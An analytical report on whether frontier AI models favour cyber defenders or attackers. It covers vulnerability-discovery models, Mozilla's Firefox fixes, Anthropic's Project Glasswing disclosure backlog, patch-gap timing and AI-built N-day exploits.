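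The cost of either approach depends on how many places need protection. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders might not be able to afford the most powerful AI for all their systems, while attackers could still afford to use it against one part of those systems.

Suppose there are 1,000 separate water companies and a government can protect 950. If attackers choose their targets at random and losses add up, this prevents about 95% of the damage. But attackers can look for the 50 companies without protection, so the benefit may be much smaller. If a successful attack on any one company would be a catastrophe, 95% coverage is far from enough, because 50 companies are still exposed.

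The most direct test of how much a lead changes outcomes is to compare it with parity, keeping everything else the same. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, in which defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities and attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When successful defence also required keeping services running and preventing every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper treats this as an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a real advantage for either side. The results show that a domain's apparent balance can depend on how strictly researchers define successful defence.

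Evidence from real companies is harder to obtain, but Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview allowed a useful comparison. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares American companies that had the model with Chinese technology companies that could not get it. The Chinese companies could use other AI models, so the study estimates the effect of having a lead in AI rather than of having AI at all.

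Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese group. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. But Anthropic did not choose the companies at random, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes.

Mosk also found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, so the extra disclosures didn't lead to more exploitation. They probably included flaws that attackers would otherwise have found later, but there is no sign yet that attackers ran short of flaws to use. When one successful attack is enough to cause the harm, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the share.

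## Whether software flaws run out or keep being replaced

Attackers run short of flaws only if defenders remove them faster than developers add new ones. If a program has a fixed number of flaws, one thorough clean-up during the lag could protect it for years, even after attackers get an equally good model. If every update brings new flaws, defenders have to keep searching, and they may need a better model than the attackers have to find most of the new flaws first.

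### Mozilla's claim that "the defects are finite"

In April 2026, Mozilla had just repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. That month, in *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all.

Browser makers previously tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and did not expect to remove every flaw. Attackers had the advantage because an expert could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders couldn't give a whole browser that much attention. Mozilla thinks AI will erode this advantage by making expert-level searches cheap.

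Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla therefore doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of flaw, especially since Firefox has a modular design meant to let people reason about whether it works correctly.

The first observation is good evidence that AI can now do the experts' work. The second is weaker, because a model about as good as the best researchers would mostly find what they could find. We can infer little from its results about what a much better model would find. The point about modules is more persuasive because it concerns Firefox itself, although attackers already combine flaws from different parts of the browser.

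Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws may get harder to find at least as fast as models get better at finding them. The flaws would still be finite, but defenders could no longer expect to find them all. Mozilla calls human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain" in browsers and operating systems, so its optimism depends partly on how people write software from now on.

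Whether software flaws run out also depends on what happens after the clean-up. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. One reader commented that unless Mozilla also changes how it develops software, it will be patching similar flaws next month.

Discoveries of flaws in Firefox continued. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in one October release. 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026) reports that repairing flaws now takes 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

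This doesn't refute Mozilla, because the clean-up may be unfinished. The published counts are also a poor guide. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Firefox now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them as it used to. The age of the flaws would be more informative. If most were already in the code in April, the stock of old flaws is shrinking, but if most came with later updates, developers are adding new flaws in place of those the clean-up removed.

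### What older software shows

In 2004, Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether years of repairs were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in any one version of a program as it ages. In the simplest model, a version starts with N flaws and people find each one at a constant rate b, so at time t they find

N × b × e^(−bt)

flaws per unit of time. This number falls steadily because fewer flaws remain.

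Rescorla looked in a public database for a fall in the rate at which flaws were discovered, and found no clear sign of one in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, and only one of the four years from 1997 to 2000 showed a clear decline. The most favourable analysis, which ignored a known bias in the data, implied that half of all flaws are found within roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years. Even at that rate, between 6% and 14% of the original flaws would remain undiscovered after ten years.

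The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) concluded from this that the supply of flaws is "practically inexhaustible". Its rule of thumb was one serious flaw per 3,000 lines of code, or about 10,000 in a program of 30 million lines.

But a large, finite supply of flaws would also produce a constant rate of discovery if people searched it slowly. If they found 100 of those 10,000 flaws a year, the supply would shrink by only 5% in five years, too little to detect in data as irregular as Rescorla's. If AI found 5,000 a year instead, the same program would soon run low on flaws. Rescorla's results are therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI could use up flaws, though they are good evidence about how slowly people did.

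In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with more precise data. They searched the version history of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, to learn when each flaw entered the code. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already present in the first version studied.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end. Progress was slow, though, as half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated an earlier and faster decline from a smaller data set.

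OpenBSD also shows why it is risky to declare a clean-up complete. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there that must have been in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Experts examining the code missed it for another two decades after that.

None of these studies has a record of how hard people were searching. The number of reports can fall because flaws are running out or because researchers have lost interest, and it can stay constant because more people are looking for fewer flaws. AI may make search effort easier to measure, since a researcher can run the same model on every release with the same budget.

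Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines generally fell from one release to the next, but the number in newly written code rose and fell without lasting improvement. Some of the overall decline may be illusory, because people had less time to find flaws in the latest releases. Still, the most likely explanation is that old code gets safer as people repair it, while developers keep adding new code that is no safer than before.

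### A proof that flaws can be unlimited

The security researcher Dan Geer described the disagreement as being about whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a program noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) try to settle the matter in *Vulnerability Abundance* by proving that a single program can have infinitely many flaws.

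Their program, the Vulnerability Factory, is 622 lines long and starts with 11 flaws. Each time someone runs it, it writes a new module containing five more. After k runs there are

11 + 5k

flaws. Whatever limit anyone proposes, enough runs will exceed it, and 200,000 runs produce over a million flaws. Each module needs its own repair, so Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that each flaw would qualify for a separate entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

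A critic could object that many of these flaws are the same programming mistake with different numbers in it. The paper's reply is that CVE's rules distinguish flaws by component as well as by cause. A critic could also object that a machine built to produce flaws reveals nothing about the mistakes programmers make by accident. The paper's reply is that the proof concerns only whether unlimited flaws can exist. That is enough to defend the theorem, but it limits what the theorem implies for ordinary software.

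Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos acknowledge this limit, writing that it may still be possible to find and patch every flaw in a particular well-engineered program. The factory never runs out of flaws because it never stops writing code, but a version of Firefox that nobody changes has a fixed amount of source code to repair. Its flaws are therefore finite, as Mozilla's argument requires, though there may be too many to find.

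So the proof doesn't contradict Mozilla's claim about today's Firefox. It is more relevant to a browser that gets updates every few weeks for decades, because its developers also keep producing modules that may contain flaws.

### When new flaws replace old ones

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats undiscovered flaws as a stock that changes over time. If U is the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, then

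dU/dt = introduction − discovery − removal.

Introduction is the rate at which new code, updates and configuration mistakes add flaws. Discovery is the rate at which people or AI find them. Removal covers flaws that disappear before anyone finds them, for example because developers rewrite or delete the code.

If developers stop introducing flaws, searchers eventually find all that remain. If developers keep introducing them, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at the level where discovery and rewriting remove flaws as fast as developers add them. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month and remove none by rewriting code, and searchers take two months on average to find each flaw, a rate of 0.5 a month. The number settles at 40, because searchers then find 0.5 × 40 = 20 flaws a month.

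A model that searches twice as fast cuts this stock to 20, but searchers still find 20 flaws a month. In the long run, the number of flaws found each month depends on how many developers introduce, and faster searching only shortens the time each flaw stays undiscovered.

When a much better model arrives, it first uncovers a rush of existing flaws. Defenders could handle this temporary rush with a single large effort during the lag, but afterwards they still have to deal with a steady flow of new flaws.

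### When repair can't keep up

Flaws must be repaired once they are found, and Faghani's model also includes a repair team with limited capacity. The backlog of known flaws grows whenever useful findings arrive faster than the team can repair them. It stays under control in the long run only if the average rate of useful findings is lower than the team's average repair capacity.

The next table uses invented numbers. A program starts with 1,000 undiscovered flaws and gains 20 a month, and its team can repair 60 a month. The columns compare slow and fast searching after five months.

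| After five months | Search rate of 0.1 a month | Search rate of 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws | 685 | 119 |
| Known flaws awaiting repair | 115 | 681 |
| Total unrepaired flaws | 800 | 800 |

Searching five times as fast hasn't reduced the number of unrepaired flaws, because the team was already repairing as many as it could. The faster search has some value because the team can choose the most dangerous of the 681 flaws to repair first. But Faghani expects overload to make such choices worse, so the team may repair minor flaws before serious ones.

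With fast searching, the team clears its backlog after about two years. It then needs only a third of its capacity to repair the 20 new flaws each month. If it could repair only 15 a month, it would never catch up, however good its model was at finding flaws.

Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems. In one test, a few hubs connected much of the network and AI made discovery eight times faster. Faghani compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which restricts connections between systems so that an intruder can't move easily between them. Segmentation weakened connections by 60%.

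Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair alone in networks with hubs, but the results seem to conflict with this. In the results table for such a network, the risk score was 0.657 with faster repair, 0.828 with segmentation and 0.623 with both.

The abstract may refer only to attacks that spread between systems, but the later discussion applies a similar claim to overall risk. The reported figures support faster repair, at least for the settings tested. Faghani used synthetic data and cautions against treating the results as measurements of real risk.

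### Who finds a flaw first

Even if new flaws never stop arriving, defenders may be safe if they usually find them before attackers do. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, give a simple formula for this. If defenders find a given flaw at rate D and attackers find it at rate A, and they search independently, the probability that defenders find it first is

D / (D + A).

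Suppose a program has 1,000 old flaws and gains 20 new ones a month. Defenders find each flaw at a rate of 0.5 a month and attackers at a rate of 0.1. Attackers then find a given flaw first with probability 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six. The table compares this with parity, where attackers also find each flaw at a rate of 0.5 a month.

| | Defenders search five times as fast | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers find a given flaw first | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
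| Old flaws that attackers find first, in total | 167 | 500 |
| New flaws that attackers find first, each month | 3.3 | 10 |

The 167 old flaws are a one-time loss, and attackers find nearly all of them within six months. The 3.3 new flaws a month continue for as long as developers add flaws at the same rate, and after a little over four years the new flaws equal the old ones in number.

The example ignores patch delay, the time it takes to write and install a fix after defenders find a flaw. Attackers who find the flaw second can still use it during that time, so these figures understate the danger.

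With the same numbers, a temporary head start can greatly reduce how many old flaws attackers find first. Suppose defenders have the new model to themselves for six months, while attackers find nothing, and then both sides search at a rate of 0.5. Only about 50 old flaws remain undiscovered after the six months, and attackers find about 25 of them first, compared with 500 without the head start.

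That is a large and lasting benefit, as the adaptation-window reading predicts. But even once attackers catch up with defenders, they still find 10 new flaws a month before defenders do. After about four years, they have found as many new flaws this way as they missed because of the defenders' head start.

The number of new flaws that attackers find first each month can be reduced in two ways. Defenders can keep searching five times as fast as attackers, which cuts it from 10 to 3.3. Or developers can introduce fewer flaws, for example by using memory-safe languages. If they introduce about 7 a month instead of 20, attackers who search as fast as defenders also find about 3.3 of them first. So even if flaws keep being replaced, defenders need a permanent lead only if attackers would find too many new flaws without it and developers can't slow the supply enough.

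AI could also increase the supply of new flaws. If developers use it to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, 40 new flaws appear each month. Attackers then find 6.7 of them first if defenders search five times as fast, and 20 if both sides search at the same speed.

Attackers don't use every flaw they find. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates that fewer than 6% of published flaws are ever exploited. The share is probably higher for flaws that attackers find themselves, since they were looking for something to use.

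The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two sides' searches are unrelated. If both sides' models miss the same hard flaws, a later model might reveal them to whichever side gets it first.

### When attackers multiply

Cosandal and colleagues also consider what happens after attackers find a flaw, citing a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a printing program. The agents first took control of a real system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

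In the main model, each active attacker attracts others to the same flaw, then uses it once and leaves. If attackers arrive faster than they leave, their expected number grows exponentially until defenders install a patch. Defenders first have to discover the flaw, which then waits in a queue for repair.

Let G be the growth rate of the attackers, D the rate at which defenders discover flaws, and P the team's spare patching capacity, meaning the rate at which it can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

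D > G and P > G.

This happens because a few flaws stay unpatched for a very long time. Longer delays are exponentially rarer, but the number of attackers grows exponentially during a delay. If that number grows faster than long delays become rare, those few flaws cause so many exploits that the average is infinite. The number of computers to attack is limited in reality, so an infinite average is best read as a sign that defenders have lost control of the worst cases.

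AI that speeds up both attackers and defenders can break this condition. In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws.

| | Before AI | Both sides twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth (G) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate (D) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity (P) | 0.20 | 1.20 |
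| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

Attacker growth more than triples when the arrival rate doubles, because the departure rate stays the same. At first, each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the net growth rate is 0.15. Doubling the arrival rate raises net growth to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, which is faster than defenders can discover flaws.

This result depends heavily on what AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which new flaws arrive and the rate at which each attacker uses a flaw and leaves. If AI doubled those rates as well, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. AI probably helps attackers finish sooner, so the example shows only that equal progress can make defence fail.

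Cosandal and colleagues also describe a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time. The number of attackers then rises and falls, and the expected number of exploits stays finite. This version is more realistic for flaws that attackers abandon when something newer appears.

In both versions, defenders who can divide a fixed total between discovery speed and patching speed do best when the discovery rate equals spare patching capacity. In the example above, patching is the weaker of the two before AI. Under the paper's formula, doubling discovery speed alone would cut the expected exploits per flaw from 34 to about 16, while doubling patching speed alone would cut them to about 5. A defender in that position would gain more from faster patching than from a model that is better only at finding flaws.

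## What defenders did with a head start in 2026

Fixing flaws was also the slow part of the largest attempt to use a head start in 2026. From 7 April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. By November, Anthropic had reported over 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched about one in eight.

### What Anthropic withheld

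The public could not use Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in May that this was because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project, so their head start probably began in March.

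Defenders used the head start mainly to search their own software for flaws. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high-severity or critical flaws, and together they had found over 10,000. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

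These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. Still, there were some signs of faster repair. One Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic published fuller figures for open-source software, which it searched itself. The table shows the results as of 22 May, after Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 projects.

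| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real, out of those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those reported | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They had to reproduce each reported flaw and judge how serious it was. Someone then had to look for an existing fix and write a careful report. About 91% of the reported flaws they checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model's rating implied. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 reported flaws include nearly 3,900 that are high or critical.

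The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on without outside confirmation from the firms, because some maintainers asked for them that way. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers also already had more work than they could handle, including many poor bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

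Most of the missing patches should have arrived by late August if maintainers mainly needed time, but the number of unpatched flaws should have kept growing if they had too much work.

### The count in November

Anthropic's later totals cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 530 reports and 75 patches. A mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), preserves the all-severity totals for May. The November column comes from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates as reports and patches come in.

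| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, and maintainers received six or seven new reports for every patch they produced. Faghani's model predicts this kind of backlog when useful findings arrive faster than a team can fix them.

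Lack of time doesn't fully explain the shortfall. By 20 August, at least 90 days had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November.

The true share is probably lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals fell because Anthropic had found many duplicate reports, and the May total may contain duplicates too. Some reports are also false alarms, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an independent check. But there would have to be a very large number of duplicates and false alarms to account for the whole backlog.

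A flaw doesn't necessarily become public when the 90-day deadline passes. The security company VulnCheck complains that the actual deadline is hard to work out, because Anthropic's policy also allows a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions.

Checking is slow too. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 suspected flaws and found that 94% of those reviewed were real. Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. An attacker with an equally good model would not need to check thousands of findings or report any, and could stop after finding one exploitable flaw.

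The trouble seems to come more from the number of reports and the shortage of people to handle them than from the difficulty of writing any one fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software and says that software makers met its deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it found. Project Zero sends far fewer reports, and many go to large companies with paid security staff.

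Businesses fixing their own code were also much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold to the public. Controlling the code apparently helped them more than having the best model would have.

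### Firefox's 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla handled the increase unusually well. It fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws, which Anthropic says is more than people reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla fixed between 60 and 70 flaws a month in February and March, then 423 in April.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the April figure. Fixes for the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview went into Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41 more. Mozilla's own searches turned up the other 111, about a third each through Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the month's fixes.

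Of the 271 flaws, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A flaw is rated high severity if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. Firefox has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually has to combine flaws to get through them, so fixing these 180 flaws didn't close 180 separate ways to take over a computer. Mozilla generally assumes a flaw can be exploited and spends its time on repairs instead of testing whether it can.

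Early access was only part of the reason Mozilla found the 271 flaws. Mozilla had already built a system around Opus 4.6 that searched the code, ran tests to confirm suspected flaws, removed duplicates and passed the results to engineers. It could put Mythos Preview into this system almost immediately, and it credits the results to its own better methods as well as better models.

Mozilla also had over 100 people contributing code to the repairs, and many worked long days. Few volunteer projects could do the same, so Firefox is better evidence of what a well-prepared defender can achieve than of what most defenders did.

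### A published fix can help attackers

During the patch gap, attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to take rare skill and a lot of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020, and 16 took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models speed up turning published fixes into exploits. Given 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits. The first took under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours, whereas the fixes had taken a median of 19 days to appear in a Firefox release.

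Mythos Preview also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, for about $2,000 each on average, even though Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private. Microsoft had labelled 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model could trigger 13 of those 14, and it gained full control of the computer through at least one labelled unlikely to be exploited. An organisation that installs only the patches for flaws labelled most likely to be exploited may therefore miss some that matter.

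The Firefox tests covered only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. An attacker also has to find victims and avoid detection. In June, the skill was still largely limited to the restricted model. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the study, produced two Firefox exploits with its safeguards off and no complete Windows exploit.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks by GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download, on six Firefox releases published between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks worked against the full browser and could read files on a user's computer. The user only had to visit a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

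Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000, but a newcomer would have to spend more, since the tests came to over $100,000 in total, including preparation. GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Google's Chrome after the researchers spent a similar amount. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The attack should now be harder to repeat, but GLM-5.3 did it the first time without using anything from a restricted model.

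### What a head start of months is worth

The danger from a published fix depends on how fast both sides act. Suppose users install a fix g days after it becomes visible, and attackers need e days to turn it into an attack. Users are then vulnerable to that attack for

g − e

days, or not at all if e is larger than g. The table compares attackers who need 30 days with attackers who need one. The waiting times are real, but the two attack speeds are only illustrative.

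| | Days until protected | Vulnerable days if an attack takes 30 days | Vulnerable days if an attack takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox with weekly releases, longest wait | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Windows computers on Microsoft's managed updates, until the forced restart | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox fixes in the Anthropic study, median | 19 | 0 | 18 |
| An organisation that patched on the day of WannaCry | 59 | 29 | 58 |
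| The credit agency Equifax in 2017 | 146 | 116 | 145 |

Organisations that patch within three weeks used to be fairly safe from attackers who needed a month, but faster attacks remove that protection. The slowest organisations were already vulnerable, and their main new problem is that far more people can now attack them.

The head start therefore helps most with flaws that defenders find and fix, with the fixes installed, before attackers have a comparable model. If a maintainer publishes a fix in May and a hospital installs it in July, attackers who later get GLM-5.3 can't use it to exploit that flaw there. If the maintainer publishes the same fix in November, attackers can start using the model that day to turn the fix into an exploit. Most of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch are now in this position. They still need fixes, but attackers with a capable model will be able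 to use each fix to locate the flaw.

Software makers can shorten this race without a better model. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Open-source projects may find secrecy difficult because volunteers often review one another's changes in public.

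### Who could adapt in time

Browsers are close to the best case for patching because they download updates by themselves and the user only has to restart them. Even so, weekly updates are slower than GLM-5.3's fastest attack.

Volunteer projects can be slower because nobody has to work on them. Anthropic says a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch, not the reports nobody has started on. Once a project publishes a fix, everyone who uses its code in their own product must adopt it too.

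Hospitals and other ordinary organisations then have to install the fixes that software makers release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that better AI for writing fixes does little for the slowest organisations, because many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. WannaCry badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service although Microsoft had published the relevant patch two months earlier. Only 19% of British businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year, according to government figures that the paper cites.

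The paper's main example is Equifax, which shows how an organisation can fail even when it has plenty of warning. In March 2017, the makers of the program Apache Struts announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, whose staff began patching immediately and within days thought they had finished. But they had missed an application on an old part of the network. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later.

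Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its computers, but the company had not done so. A six-month head start in finding flaws would hardly have helped, because Equifax already knew about this flaw and had the fix.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that AI could also have helped by examining logs and network traffic and spotting the forgotten application. Finding old computers on a network doesn't obviously require a frontier model, but someone has to connect the tool to systems that differ in every organisation and keep paying for it.

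Industrial equipment is probably the slowest to update. Factories and power stations may allow changes only during scheduled maintenance, and often only the manufacturer can update a machine's software. When Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, became public in 2014, browser and web server makers repaired their products quickly, but owners of industrial controllers had to wait for each manufacturer to adopt the new version, rebuild its own software and test it. This took weeks, and controllers whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got the update.

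The same problem affects many cheap connected devices. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that much of their software has no security team and some of it can't be patched. Gallagher, quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to such equipment, including old security cameras and door controls, because owners often don't know what they have. Owners can realistically only disconnect, isolate or replace these devices. None of these steps requires access to Mythos Preview, but all of them can take longer than the head start lasted.

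### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Defenders had less of a head start than the dates suggest if attackers could already do the same work with other models. Some researchers gave small open-weight models the code containing several of the best-known flaws Anthropic had found, and the models recognised some of them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. It also reported that the security firm Aisle claimed its own AI system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing service, so its claim calls for the same caution as Anthropic's.

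Critics object that the researchers had pointed the small models at the relevant code. To see why this matters, suppose a program has 10,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises eight of the ten flaws, but also raises a false alarm on one in ten of the clean files. Testing it only on the ten flawed files would show an 80% success rate, but running it on the whole program would produce 999 false alarms along with the eight real flaws, leaving someone to check about 126 reports for each real flaw.

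The objection is a good one, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence. Mozilla also points its models at particular files and tells them there is a bug to find, though unlike the researchers, it doesn't know whether there is one. Its system then makes the model prove each suspected flaw with a working test, which removes many false alarms. If a small model can reliably prove flaws this way, someone could run it cheaply on every file, and the researchers' hints would matter much less.

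Anthropic accepts part of the sceptics' case. It wrote in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting them. Mozilla's experience with Opus 4.6 supports the claim that public models can find many flaws, and the tests by Xiao and colleagues support the claim that they are worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably smaller than its early publicity implied, but it had a large advantage in building attacks, which is where withholding it most plausibly gained time.

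### When comparable models arrived, and whether attacks rose

That time ran out between late August and early November, when an open-weight model probably matched Mythos Preview. Glasswing's partners therefore had about five to seven months from the announcement, plus the few weeks they had already spent with Mythos Preview. jyn also warned about GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper model released in September, because it gave people with little money dangerous hacking skills.

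Attackers were interested in open-weight models before then. In June, when GLM-5.2 was only days or weeks old, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards, according to a GuidePoint Security consultant in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Digital Today also describes two flaws that attackers exploited within a day of disclosure, one after 20 hours and the other after 9 hours 41 minutes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker build an exploit in nine hours and aim it at government customers. Cohen says many organisations take longer than that just to meet and approve a patch.

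But Cohen's account dates from July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so that model can't explain what Cohen described. These cases show that some attackers were already fast, but they don't show that attacks became more common after comparable models spread. Mosk's broader comparison found no change in the number of exploited flaws, but it can't rule out a rise that affected both groups of companies.

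It may also be too early to see one. Criminals need time to start using a new model, and their victims need time to notice the attacks. If an attacker had used GLM-5.3 to break into a company on 1 September and the company had taken as long as Equifax to notice, it would have discovered the intrusion on 16 November. Experts told Axios in July that they expected attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders did.

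## Lasting hardening compared with continual detection

Most fixes that defenders made in 2026 removed one flaw each, so a better model may still find another in the same program. Defenders can judge whether a protection will last longer than these fixes by asking whether it would still work, unchanged, if the attacker got a better model.

Suppose a hospital disconnects its drug-dispensing machine from the internet and also buys a filter for fraudulent emails. Disconnecting the machine still protects it from distant attackers when they get a better model, because they have no connection to use. But a better model can write an email unlike any the filter was built to catch, and the filter then fails until the supplier updates it.

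Hardening removes something an attack needs, such as a network connection. Detection usually relies on a sign that accompanies the attack but isn't necessary to it, such as clumsy English in a fraudulent email. Criminals can use a language model to correct the English, and the fraud works just as well.

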